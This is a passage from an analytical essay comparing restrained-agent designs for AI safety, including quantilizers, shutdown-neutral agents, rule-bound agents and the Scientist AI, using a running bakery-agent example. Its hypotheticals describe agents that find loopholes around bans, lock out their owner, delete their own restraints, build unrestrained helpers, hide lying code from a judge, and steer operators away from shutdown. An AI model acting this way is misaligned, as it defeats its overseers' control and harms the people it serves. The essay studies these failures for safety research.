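Under non-aggregative deontology, a million deaths are not a greater harm than one, because each person suffers only their own death. Some philosophers who hold this view would choose whom to save by flipping a coin weighted by the number of people on each side. If the choice were between extinction and losing half the population, extinction would have a one in three chance.

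D'Alessandro suspects that most people would take a conclusion like this as strong evidence against the theory, but says nobody can rely on an AI to do the same. This is a good reason not to build a system that reasons strictly from moral axioms. The argument is less convincing for a system that learns morality from human writing, because that system might also learn to distrust such conclusions.

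The simplest repair is to give harms less weight. If they counted only twice as much as benefits, the life in the example would score 80 − 40 = 40, and having children would be permissible. But the closer the two weights are, the more the theory resembles consequentialism. Designers could also add safety rules that override the moral theory, but these would have the same problems with risk as any other absolute ban.

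In the example of settling planets, the agent is dangerous because its duty to prevent its own *future* wrongs gives it a reason to interfere with other people. A rule that covers only the present action, like the rule against lying at the start of this section, doesn't give it that reason.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A rule that is harmless in itself can still fail because the agent's goal gives the agent a reason to get around it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a case where an agent prefers plan X and designers add a penalty P to exclude it. The agent may then choose X′, the plan most similar to X that doesn't trigger P.

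For example, the bakery's owner forbids threatening emails, so her agent threatens the supplier by telephone. She then forbids all threats, so the agent implies one by telling the supplier, truthfully, that the bakery has 40,000 followers who like to read about bad flour.

According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, designers should expect this problem when the agent searches for any plan that achieves its goal, the designers cannot list all the relevant alternatives, and the agent does not fully understand what they value. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on playing in the center works because anyone can check that no other square is strategically equivalent. In the real world, an agent that wants to make people happy but may not give them heroin will probably find another drug with much the same effect. Similarly, when a profitable practice becomes illegal, people often switch to one that barely complies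 with the new law.

The article recommends that designers approve a limited set of strategies instead of trying to forbid all the bad ones. A quantilizer does something similar by choosing only from its base policy. The drawback is that the agent can't use a good strategy nobody thought to approve.

Carlsmith points out that the problem is worst when an agent has many ways to take over. Suppose the rules have a 99% chance of covering any particular way, and these chances are independent. The chance that the rules cover every way is then about 90% if there are ten and about 0.004% if there are a thousand. An agent with enough options might take control even if it had perfect human scruples, because it could find an honest and lawful way to do so. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to restrict an agent's options from the outside as well as shape its motives.

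### Byrnes's mixed agent

Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, proposes using one broad concept in place of a list of forbidden acts. His example is a paperclip-making agent that gives each plan two scores, one for how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be many paperclips and one for how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". The agent combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and chooses the plan with the best combined score. It would learn both concepts much as people do, for example by reading books and watching videos.

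Suppose the bakery's agent could increase this year's profit by locking the owner out in January and returning her keys in December.

| Plan | Profit score | "Owner will remain in control" score | Average with equal weights | Average with 80% weight on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order as usual | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Lock the owner out until December | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

With equal weights, the agent orders as usual. With 80% of the weight on profit, it locks her out.

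The owner is in control at the end of the year under either plan, so an agent that ranked plans only by their final states would have no reason related to control to prefer either. This is why Byrnes says that "the humans will remain in control" is not a ranking of final states. "The humans will ultimately wind up in control" would be such a ranking, but an agent could achieve that outcome by taking power and giving it back much later.

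One commenter objected that a final state can contain a record of everything that came before, such as a logbook. Byrnes replied that an agent that cared about the logbook would falsify it if it could. If it couldn't, a preference about the logbook would amount to a preference about the whole history. Another commenter asked why wanting humans to be in control at every future moment isn't just a preference about the future. It is one if "outcome" includes everything that happens from now on, and Byrnes's agent then counts as a consequentialist. But unlike an agent that cares only about the final state, it still has a reason not to take power temporarily.

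Having preferences about whole histories doesn't by itself make an agent safe. A third commenter said Turner had found even more power-seeking among such agents than among agents with preferences about states. In Byrnes's proposal, the safety comes from the particular preference that humans stay in control.

Byrnes accepts that an agent that cares only about paperclips would make more of them. But he notes that people also care about things other than future results and still invented rocket engines.

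The most serious objection is that the proposal is too vague to test. One commenter called it "way too abstract" and asked Byrnes to define human control mathematically in a toy environment. Without such a definition, nobody can check whether an agent that values human control enough to be safe would still be useful, or whether it might gradually disempower people through steps that each seem harmless. The commenter added that MIRI had worked on the problem much more concretely and had not solved it.

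Byrnes replied that he couldn't give a mathematical theory of "going to the football game" either, but that people still use that concept to make plans. He described his proposal as a research direction and a reply to the claim that this kind of work is doomed. He also said he had become somewhat more skeptical of the direction over the previous two years.

This is a fair answer to the claim that such an agent is impossible, but it doesn't make the proposal testable. Heitzig and Potham's formula for human power is one attempt at the missing mathematics, although people could have a lot of power by their definition without being in charge of the AI.

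Another commenter worried that the part of the agent that makes plans would learn to fool the part that recognizes human control. Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She would refuse a machine that only made her believe she had saved it, because she is applying her own concept, not trying to pass an outside test. But she might disagree with a colleague about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count as saving it. An agent and its owner could similarly disagree about what counts as human control. Byrnes suggests that the agent could give a lower score to plans that fit its concepts poorly, or ask a person about them, but he considers the problem hard and unsolved.

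### Refusing to go rogue

Carlsmith also expects the safety of advanced AI to depend largely on its motives about its own actions, but he thinks these motives can be imperfect and even quite unlike human ones. His essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems strange, inhuman drives. In their view, a superintelligent system would take over the world and pursue these drives until almost nothing that people value was left.

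Carlsmith accepts that it would be disastrous for a system to optimize the whole future according to such drives. He thinks developers should instead aim for a system that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or taking over. This system checks whether each action follows its instructions. It doesn't try to maximize how many instructions it follows over time, so it would obey an order to shut down even though it could then obey no further orders. It could still spend ten years trying to make money if an instruction required it.

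Carlsmith compares this system to a program that recognizes cats in photographs. The program may classify images in an inhuman way and make mistakes no person would make, but it can still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, a system's reasons for refusing to take over could be very strange, as long as it refuses in the situations it actually faces.

The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because ordinary photographs aren't chosen to confuse the program. An agent searches for plans that serve its goal, so it may be especially likely to find harmful plans that its refusals don't cover. Its mistakes could also be irreversible. Carlsmith's comparison excludes systems that deliberately deceive their testers, and he agrees that strange motives make a system harder to predict. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that the approach could work, but shares their alarm at having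 to rely on it for systems smarter than people.

Unlike Barrington, Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea. An agent that put honesty above everything else might become obsessed with reducing the chance that anything it said would count as a lie. If it had several absolute rules, it might face a choice in which every option broke one of them. People might also want an agent to lie if the stakes were high enough, though Carlsmith is much less sure that they would ever want an exception to a rule against killing everyone.

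Barrington's rounding partly addresses this criticism because very small risks of breaking a rule no longer affect the agent's choice. Carlsmith would instead give each rule a limited weight. If the weight is too low, the benefits of seizing power will outweigh the rule, and if the weight is too high, the agent will be too cautious to be useful.

A large enough reward can outweigh a rule with limited weight, just as it can outweigh a penalty for blocking the shutdown button. To prevent this, designers would have to cap the score the agent can get from its goal, or know in advance the most it could gain by breaking the rule.

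## What the designs share and where they differ

Each of the seven designs depends on its designers getting something right, such as how much weight to give a rule, and each gives up some ability in exchange for its guarantee.

| Design | Where the restraint sits | What people must trust | Guarantee | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | How hard the agent searches | The base policy | Expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's | Plans that the base policy almost never produces |
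| Short-horizon agent | How far ahead reward counts | The cutoff, and the overseer's judgment of each step | No incentive for schemes that pay off only after the cutoff | Good long plans that the overseer can't appreciate |
| Pessimistic agent | How the agent treats uncertainty | The mentor, and a list of world models that includes the true one | The agent is unlikely to be the first to cause any simple kind of event | New ideas that the mentor doesn't try first |
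| Agent with a side-effect penalty | The reward | The baseline, the auxiliary goals and the size of the penalty | None in general, only good results in small simulated worlds | Large changes, including good ones |
| Scientist AI | The absence of goals | The training data and the training method | A bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor | The ability to act |
| Shutdown-neutral agent | Preferences about how long it runs | The training method, and whoever holds the switch | The agent doesn't resist shutdown if resisting is costly however long it runs | Extra running time, even when that would be useful |
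| Rule-bound agent | The kinds of act it will consider | The wording of the rules, the limit on risk and the training method | The agent rejects acts that break a rule if it has a permitted alternative | Cases where breaking the rule would do more good |

These guarantees differ widely in scope. A quantilizer's bound applies to every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. The short-horizon and shutdown-neutral designs each remove only one motive for causing harm.

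Suppose the bakery's agent could get cheaper flour by threatening the supplier, which the owner would never do. A quantilizer won't send the threat if its base policy matches her habits. A pessimistic agent will probably leave the decision to her. An agent with a side-effect penalty might send the threat, depending on the size of the penalty, and a short-horizon agent will send it if the saving comes soon enough. The Scientist AI only predicts what the threat would achieve. An agent with a rule against threats refuses to send it. The shutdown-neutral agent sends it, but doesn't stop the owner from switching the agent off afterward.

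The parts of these designs that people must trust tend to be least reliable in situations nobody has met before. An imitator has no examples of what the owner would do there, a mentor has no experience to draw on, and whoever wrote the rules didn't have the case in mind. A very capable agent is likely to create such situations often.

### Whether rationality favors maximizers

Even if designers get all of this right, the agent might not stay restrained. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says that alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility. If that is true of every capable agent, a restraint that conflicts with maximizing expected utility can't last.

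The usual argument for this assumption is that other ways of choosing are self-defeating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. The diner then accepts two free trades, from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less.

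Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Yudkowsky says the diner followed a "dominated strategy", meaning that another strategy does strictly better. The diner could have kept the first slice and saved the penny.

To get from pizza to expected utility, the argument uses a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries and whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

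- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, though it may rank them equal.
- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z.
- Continuity: its preferences change smoothly as the probabilities change.

An agent that satisfies the four axioms of expected utility theory acts as if it gave every outcome a number and maximized the expected value of that number. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defends all four axioms using money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent who violates an axiom worse off. According to the coherence argument, a sufficiently capable agent will notice such losses and stop incurring them, so it will end up as a maximizer.

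The argument is a problem for only some of the seven designs. It doesn't affect a short-horizon agent, which already maximizes expected reward up to its cutoff, or an agent with a side-effect penalty, which already maximizes expected reward minus the penalty. It also doesn't affect the Scientist AI, which makes no choices of its own.

The other four designs do conflict with the axioms. A shutdown-neutral agent violates completeness, because it has no stable ranking of short lives against long ones. A quantilizer picks at random from its best plans even though its proxy ranks some of them above others. A rule-bound agent can violate independence, and so can Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. Suppose the pessimistic agent can't tell whether tomorrow will be hot or cold. Ice cream would earn 1 point on a hot day and 0 on a cold one, and soup would earn 0 on a hot day and 1 on a cold one.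 Each dish is worth 0 in the worst case, but tossing a coin between them averages half a point in either weather. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to either dish, which independence forbids.

### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that an agent with preferences over whole histories can behave in any way and still count as a perfect utility maximizer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever an agent does, some utility function rates the resulting history above all others.

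Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* applies this to the pizza example. If the diner doesn't care about toppings and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, the same trades are cheap entertainment. Nobody can tell from the trades alone whether the diner has made a mistake, because that depends on what the diner wants.

Yudkowsky's own examples assume what somebody wants. In one, a hospital administrator called Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If Robert cares only about the number of lives saved, a condition Yudkowsky states explicitly, he must act as though he put a consistent price on a life, because otherwise he could save more people with the same money. If Robert had promised the child a transplant and cared about keeping promises, he could pay for it without being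 inconsistent.

A coherent agent is dangerous only if it also cares mainly about outcomes. But having preferences over whole histories isn't enough to make an agent safe. A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* pointed out that the early papers on utility indifference and corrigibility already used utility functions over whole histories and did not solve the shutdown problem.

Yudkowsky later argued that training would supply the missing assumption, because grading an AI system on later outcomes would remove both strategies that run in circles and any exotic preference for doing so. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also argues that a pressure of this kind exists, even though a creature that only twitches maximizes some utility function.

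Two participants in the later debate discussed the idea using the example of a play stock market in a school, where the pupils don't care about the pretend money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. One argued that anyone who did want money could easily profit from the pupils' trades, but no theorem would make the pupils stop. The other answered that the pupils would soon run out of money, and people who traded coherently would then set the prices. That answer fairly describes how a market selects its traders, but whether it describes AI development depends on what developers select for.

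### Thornley, Barrington and Zhi-Xuan on the axioms

Other critics accept that an agent may care about outcomes but deny that it has to satisfy the axioms. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the axioms and contains nothing about dominated strategies or exploitation. Money pumps are a separate defense of those axioms, so the defense of each axiom has to succeed before the theorem applies.

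Thornley thinks the defense of completeness fails, and his shutdown proposal works only if it does. Suppose the earlier agent, whose possible lives last one or two nights, is on course for Long A, worth 10 points. It has no preference between Long A and Short A, so it might agree to swap Long A for Short A. It also has no preference between Short A and Long B, worth 9 points, so it might swap again. It would then have exchanged Long A for a life of the same length that it likes less.

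The agent can avoid this by never accepting an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up Long A, it refuses Long B and keeps Short A. Another researcher, Sami Petersen, has stated this kind of rule precisely and argues that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. But an agent that couldn't remember what it had turned down might still lose points.

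Barrington replies differently for agents with absolute rules. His example of Ronnie and the revolver violates the Sure Thing Principle, a close relative of independence. Under this principle, if you should do something when E is true, and should also do it when E is false, then you should do it. But Ronnie should pull the trigger only if he doesn't know which chamber is loaded.

A money pump shows that an agent with such preferences will accept a worse outcome than it could have had. Barrington answers that a believer in absolute duties doesn't judge acts by outcomes alone. Having a duty not to kill means refusing to kill even for a better result, so the agent hasn't failed by its own standards.

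He also denies that training would push the agent to abandon its duties. If the reward penalizes taking too great a risk of killing, an agent that kills to get a better outcome does not maximize reward. If one system proposes actions and another vetoes them, the first learns that forbidden proposals get no reward. Both replies depend on the training signal containing the duty, so the pressure would return if a developer later retrained the same agent on profit alone.

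Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that rationality does not require complete preferences, only that someone could extend them into a complete and coherent set. They also point out that for many utility functions, no agent could compute the coherent choice in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that a powerful AI may still look coherent to people because they are not clever enough to spot its mistakes.

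Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base a design on this. Suppose the bakery's owner sometimes asks her agent to plan the month's orders, which is hard and earns it about 5 points a night, and sometimes to count flour sacks, which is easy and earns it 9. If the agent adds up its points across all her requests, it has a reason to persuade her to ask for sack counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give it complete preferences only between histories with the same sequence of requests, and no preference between histories with different sequences. It would then do each job as well as it could without trying to influence which job it gets. This extends Thornley's idea from how long the agent runs to what the owner asks for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't clear how to build such preferences into a large system.

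I think the coherence argument doesn't prove that capable agents must be maximizers, but a weaker prediction still holds. Developers who choose agents purely by results will tend to remove any restraint that makes the results worse. This would apply even to a short-horizon agent, whose preferences are coherent. The pressure then comes from the developers, who can change what they reward.

### Whether the restraint lasts

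An agent might also remove its own restraint, or build a successor without it. In an online debate with Byrnes, one critic argued that this is a particular danger for restraints on an agent's own acts. An AI that wants more people to live will build a successor that wants the same, because the successor's actions affect how many people live, but an AI that objects only to committing murder itself need not care whether its successor does. The critic compared this to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels it may be happy to let another person pick them up, and might even choose to lose the disgust if it got in the way of something important.

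Suppose the bakery's agent has a rule against lying to suppliers and writes a small program to negotiate with them. The rule allows the agent to write a program that lies, because writing it isn't itself a lie, and such a program may get cheaper flour. If the agent instead wanted suppliers to have true beliefs, a program that lied to them would defeat that goal.

Byrnes had already given a partial answer in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. A capable agent would normally drop its restraint only as part of a plan, and it would evaluate that plan while the restraint was still in place. His mixed agent scores plans partly on whether "the humans will remain in control", so a plan to remove that criterion would score poorly on it.

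In the earlier bakery example, the agent could also have a third plan, in which it deletes its concern for the owner's control and then locks her out. Before the deletion, the agent expects the same result as from an ordinary lockout, so it gives this plan the same scores, 1.0 for profit and 0.1 for control. With equal weights, the plan averages 0.55, compared with 0.80 for ordering as usual, so the agent keeps its concern for her control. With 80% of the weight on profit, the plan scores 0.82 against 0.68, and the agent deletes that concern. The agent therefore preserves the restraint only if the restraint already had enough weight to prevent an ordinary lockout.

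Byrnes concedes that an agent might also lose its restraint by accident or without thinking, and his reply doesn't cover that. His reply also works only if the preference is about the owner's control, no matter who threatens that control. In the debate, he said that a wish for the world to keep some property continuously would carry over to successors, even though it isn't only about the distant future. The critic agreed that it would carry over, but still called it a preference about consequences.

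D'Alessandro's examples showed that an agent with a duty to prevent its own future wrongs may interfere with other people to avoid committing them. Designers of rule-bound agents can avoid that danger by having each rule cover only the present act, but such a rule may not apply to the agent's successors. If they widen the rule to cover whatever its successors do, the agent again has a reason to control the future.

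A narrower extension might be enough. Byrnes suggested that people's notion of responsibility covers what they build, so someone who builds a robot that murders their friend has still been a bad friend. Designers could similarly treat knowingly building a lying program as a kind of lying, without giving the agent a duty to prevent lies in general. The critic accepted that this could provide a lot of stability, but thought that the versions with fewer loopholes looked more like goals about consequences.

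Another participant thought the comparison with disgust was unfair. Suppose developers ask an AI that sincerely values integrity to build a successor with the same integrity, and to tell them if it won't make a serious effort. An honest AI would either do the job or admit that it wouldn't. The critic agreed, given those assumptions, but doubted that anyone knows how to build integrity that would survive a large increase in the AI's intelligence and options. The other participant replied that developers could at least test for it, as long as the AI wasn't already deceiving them.

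That exchange is mostly about agents with something close to human virtues. For each of the seven designs, the answer depends on whether building an unrestrained helper would conflict with that design's restraint.

| Design | Does the restraint stop the agent from building an unrestrained helper? |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Usually, because the bound includes any harm the helper does. A base policy that often builds such programs gives little protection. |
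| Short-horizon agent | Not if the helper is useful before the cutoff. The agent doesn't care what the helper does later. |
| Pessimistic agent | Probably, if a simple test can recognize such a helper and the mentor hasn't built one. |
| Agent with a side-effect penalty | Only if the helper changes what the agent itself could achieve. |
| Scientist AI | It builds nothing, but people can build an agent from its answers. |
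| Shutdown-neutral agent | No. Exact copies would be neutral, but other helpers might not be. |
| Rule-bound agent | Only if a rule covers what the agent builds. |

The quantilizer and the pessimistic agent do best here because their guarantees cover building a helper like any other action. The short-horizon agent does surprisingly badly. Suppose the bakery's agent starts a program to find cheap flour before midnight and gives it a permanent budget. Stopping the program at midnight would take effort and gain the agent nothing, so the program may keep buying flour for years.

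*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a peer-reviewed paper, questions the other half of the critic's comparison, the claim that an agent which wants an outcome will make sure its successors want it too. It argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has.

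The argument may be right about what rationality requires, but it matters little for an unrestrained consequentialist. Such an agent chooses by predicted outcomes while it still has its goal, so it won't give up the goal if it predicts that doing so will lead to less of what it wants. The argument applies better to agents that choose in some looser way. But those agents might drop their restraints as easily as their goals, so the argument offers little reassurance to designers who need a restraint to last.

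### Whether restraint is alignment under another name

Byrnes doubts that restraint is a separate approach from alignment. In his view, the only way to limit the impact of an AGI that works like a human brain is through its motivation system. The AGI would avoid large side effects, or follow human norms, because it wanted to. An impact limit is then one more candidate motivation, and designers still have to work out how to give the AGI any particular motivation.

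Whether these designs count as aligned depends partly on how alignment is defined, since Byrnes's definition includes any restraint that designers deliberately put into an AGI's motives. The practical question is whether a restraint is easier to describe, instill and check than a full set of good goals.

The restraint in these designs is usually much easier to describe than human values. A time horizon is a single date, and Thornley's condition about the length of trajectories fits in two sentences. Designers can specify either one without describing what people value or deciding what a good future looks like.

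A more ambitious target can also go wrong in ways that a simple one doesn't. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* describes how an AI designed to prefer whatever future its overseer would prefer might resist shutdown, kill the overseer and take apart their brain to learn exactly what they wanted. It would then create the future they would have preferred. A plain unwillingness to resist shutdown avoids this particular disaster, if designers can instill it.

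Developers don't have to instill restraint in some designs. A quantilizer that draws ten samples from its base policy and keeps the best one is restrained by a few lines of ordinary, readable code. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and BoMAI are also restrained by rules for choosing that are part of the algorithm. Byrnes's claim is wrong for these designs as written. However, the code doesn't make the base policy or the mentor trustworthy, and the theoretical algorithms are far too slow to run.

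The claim is right once developers train a network to behave like one of these algorithms. A network trained with MONA may be short-sighted, or it may have long-term goals and have learned to please its overseer. To rule out the second possibility, developers have to know something about the network's motives, which is the problem they were trying to avoid.

Side-effect penalties are in between. In a gridworld, a program can calculate the penalty from random auxiliary goals, and no motivation is needed. In a real bakery, somebody has to decide which changes matter, and the agent has to recognize them in cases nobody listed. Shah suspects that a useful and safe impact measure can't be independent of human values, which supports Byrnes here. The agent would then have to follow human norms about damage, which is a fairly demanding form of alignment.

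Rule-bound agents support Byrnes's view most clearly. Barrington himself says his solution "reduces corrigibility to the more general task of alignment". The list of duties is short, but interpreting a duty not to manipulate people takes much of the understanding that full alignment would need.

The shutdown-neutral agent is the most promising version of the simpler target. Its restraint has to be part of its preferences, so Byrnes is right that this is alignment. But the target doesn't depend on human values, and developers can easily check whether an agent chooses between short and long lives at random. The experiments so far support only part of the case. Language models learned to choose fairly randomly, but they were often still willing to give something up to change the odds of shutdown, which is the behavior developers wanted to prevent.

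Some systems need no alignment of this kind because they have no motives about the wider world. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that most AI systems were still tools in this sense. A route planner stops when it finds a route or runs out of time, and it can't want to keep running because it has no representation of itself. The Scientist AI is an attempt to preserve this lack of motive in a system that knows a great deal about the world, including AI systems like itself. Its designers don't need to give it the right goal, but they need to know that training hasn't given it a goal. Checking that its answers are accurate isn't enough, because a predictor with a hidden goal could also answer accurately whenever someone was able to check.

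## How restrained systems are meant to help with alignment

Several researchers who work on restrained systems hope to use them to solve the alignment problem later. A system that is safe for now might do research, check other systems, or avoid a catastrophe while people work out how to align its successors.

### A researcher that people can believe

Bengio and colleagues would ask the Scientist AI whether anyone can design a reliably safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. They want such an agent because people may need one to defend against a rogue system that someone else has built.

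An ordinary AI agent could do the same research, but people would have less reason to trust its answers. If it had goals, it might recommend a design that served those goals, for example by writing code with a back door that no human reviewer could find. The Scientist AI would have no reason to add a back door if its designers had succeeded in keeping it free of goals.

The plan's weakest point is probably that even an honest researcher can be wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly mistaken conclusions even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Before releasing a new system, developers would need to estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing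 a goal of its own. They can't measure this directly without giving the system a real opportunity to cause a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests, and people are bad at judging how strong that evidence is. Later experiments correct such errors in most sciences, but here the correction might come only after the developers had released a dangerous system.

Developers can also reach a wrong conclusion by combining sound results badly. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.03% if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 20% if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be a bigger problem when AI systems do the research, because copies of one model have the same training and therefore make many of the same mistakes.

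They also expect agents trained on human approval to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. This matters less for the Scientist AI, because its developers wouldn't train it to win approval. Without goals, it would also have no motive to deceive people. But someone would still have to find its mistakes, and it could make errors unlike any a person would make or depend on arguments that nobody could follow.

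### A judge for less trusted agents

A restrained system could also check the work of an ordinary agent that does the research. One example is the Scientist AI's guardrail, which blocks actions that are too likely to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues would use the Scientist AI both after an agent's release and during its training, when it would examine the agent's behavior, invent situations to test it and suggest changes. The full Scientist AI doesn't exist yet, so they propose adapting current language models to do the judging in the meantime, though they admit these would not be perfectly reliable.

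Suppose an ordinary agent in the bakery writes a program to negotiate with suppliers, and a second system, the judge, has to approve it. The judge will probably reject a program that lies in its first message. It may well approve one that lies only when flour is scarce, if the agent has hidden that part of the code well. The agent needs only one flaw that the judge overlooks. Bengio and colleagues accept that more research is needed on whether a guardrail would work against an agent that hides its goals.

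A judge also doesn't make the other agent better aligned. If the judge blocks a bad program, the agent still has the goals that led it to write that program. The owner gains some protection and evidence, but she still has to use the evidence to correct the agent.

### Correcting the goals bit by bit

Cole Wyeth of AIXI Labs doubts that designers should aim directly at giving an AI the right values. In a comment on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, he describes the closest thing he has to a plan he trusts, in which the system keeps asking people to clarify its goals, without doing too much damage in the meantime, and its goals gradually approach what they want. He thinks theory is better suited to this than to specifying values exactly, because a limit on damage might still hold despite an error that would ruin a description of human values.

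Wyeth describes the plan in a single sentence and leaves much of it to be worked out. The damage has to stay small until the corrections are finished. If the bakery's owner needs a hundred months to correct everything her agent has misunderstood, even a 0.1% chance of disaster each month adds up to about a 10% chance over the whole period.

The agent also must not distort the corrections it receives, and this requirement seems the most likely to fail. The agent could ask the owner whether she wants cheaper flour without mentioning that it plans to threaten the supplier. She would say yes, and the agent would be no closer to what she really wants. AIXI Labs describes the central problem in essentially this way, as how to teach an agent to act for people without the agent corrupting the teaching.

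Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does part of what Wyeth wants, because it hands control to its mentor when it is unsure. It learns from the mentor's actions what is safe and what works, but it still maximizes the same reward, so a mistake in the reward would remain.

### A fallback if alignment fails

Thornley's shutdown-neutral agent could help more modestly. If a developer tries to align it and fails, the developer can switch it off, study what went wrong and try again.

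Thornley gives four reasons why the first attempt might fail. Developers may reward the wrong behavior. Even if they reward the right behavior, the agent may learn the wrong lesson. They can't check what it has learned, and the agent may begin to work against them partway through training.

His own condition, POST, largely avoids two of these problems, because developers can reward it without describing human wishes and can see which lengths the agent chooses. The other two problems remain. An agent might learn to choose at random only in situations that resemble its training. An agent that was already working against its developers might choose at random just to avoid further training. If alignment failed and people needed the fallback, it could therefore fail for the same reasons.

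Current tests can't rule this out. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning ordinary agent tasks into shutdown tests, checks whether an agent complies when asked to stop. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. The tests also cover only goals from the agent's instructions, whereas a fallback has to work for goals the agent picked up by accident in training. *ShutdownMod* suggests putting the shutdown mechanism where agents could tamper with it, and testing models that researchers have deliberately misaligned.

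### Theory as a guide

The theory might be useful even if nobody builds one of the seven designs. *How theory can help AI safety* discusses agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they behave. According to the paper, this field is likely to produce results more like Einstein's equation E = mc² than like numbers engineers can use directly. The equation showed that matter contained an enormous amount of energy before anyone knew how to release it. A mathematical description of a corrigible agent could similarly give engineers a good reason to work toward building one.

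Theory can also show that something is impractical, as chaos theory did for forecasting the weather a month ahead. *How theory can help AI safety* expresses hope for a comparable result about agents that maximize a slightly wrong version of human values, and says there are no theorems on this question so far. Marklund and colleagues' bound on how many bits a safe goal needs is a start, although the bound is prohibitively high only under strong assumptions about human preferences.

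In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair writes that he wants to use proofs to understand how systems behave, not to build a provably safe AGI. One of his questions is whether a powerful optimizer's domain can be inherently limited. He compares optimization to potential energy, which people can contain, at least in theory. With an answer, developers could know whether any restraint is possible at high levels of ability before they debate which one to use. But Altair expects even small results to take years, and a commenter worried about how to tell whether the research was making real progress.

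AIXI Labs also hopes to use theory to establish which dangers are real. If alignment is very hard, scientists should eventually be able to make a strong case for pausing AI development through ordinary research, and the lab wants to make that case sooner. Its plans include training models to be misaligned, and it promises to publish results that contradict its expectations.

That promise matters because a lab that sets out to strengthen the case for danger could easily become biased. AIXI Labs responds in a footnote that its researchers can't expect their own estimate of the danger to rise, since if they did, they should already have raised it. They do expect the danger to become clearer to other scientists. These two views are consistent, but the second assumes that the danger is real.

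The most doubtful step in all this work is applying the theorems to real systems. A proof that one kind of ideal agent is safe gives developers a design to aim for, but not a method for training a network to behave that way.

### A short list of boundaries

If a few simple limits were enough to prevent catastrophe, researchers might not need a theory of human values. David Dalrymple, better known as davidad, calls this idea the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. *Safety First* collects his statements about it from 2022 and 2023.

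The hypothesis is that people can identify a set of understandable features of how the future might go, that humanity very probably survives if all of these features stay close to zero, and that keeping them there is feasible with technology that science could provide. One of Dalrymple's examples is that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

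Dalrymple suggests that the features should measure violations of boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and everything outside it. An AI that protected these boundaries could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but it probably couldn't cure cancer, because treating a tumor would mean crossing the body's boundary. Dalrymple would accept this limit for a while to buy time for the harder problem of working out what people would want overall. In the meantime, the AI might also do a few limited extra tasks, such as supplying clean water.

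Physical boundaries don't cover every harm. The bakery's agent could threaten a supplier by email without touching anyone, and a more persuasive system could talk people into giving up control. A complete list of boundaries would have to include a definition of when influencing someone's mind counts as a violation, which is much harder to measure than noise levels.

One commenter on *Safety First* agreed that survival is a much simpler goal than happiness. A manual on how not to kill an orangutan in a zoo would probably be a few hundred pages at most, and one for humans would be similar in many ways. But the commenter doubted that developers would ever have to settle for rules that cover only survival. If they could make an AI obey those rules, they could also tell it to avoid anything that a language model predicts people would dislike. That would give them a rough version of alignment with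 little extra effort, although the commenter didn't expect it to withstand strong optimization on its own.

Another commenter had taken the proposal to mean that the limits would hold for a moderately powerful AI but not for a superintelligence. A 2023 summary of the plan says that Dalrymple hoped to ensure safety for a few weeks while people looked for a better solution, and that relying on the limits for decades could be risky. If the hypothesis is true, a short list would be enough, but designers would still have to make a capable agent follow it, as they would with any rule-bound agent.

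### Making restraint the goal of the field

A more radical proposal is that the field should aim for restraint instead of alignment. Under this proposal, a restrained agent has no goals for which more is always better, whether it pursues them for their own sake or as a means to something else. It could have the goal of finding a cure for cancer, but not of maximizing profit.

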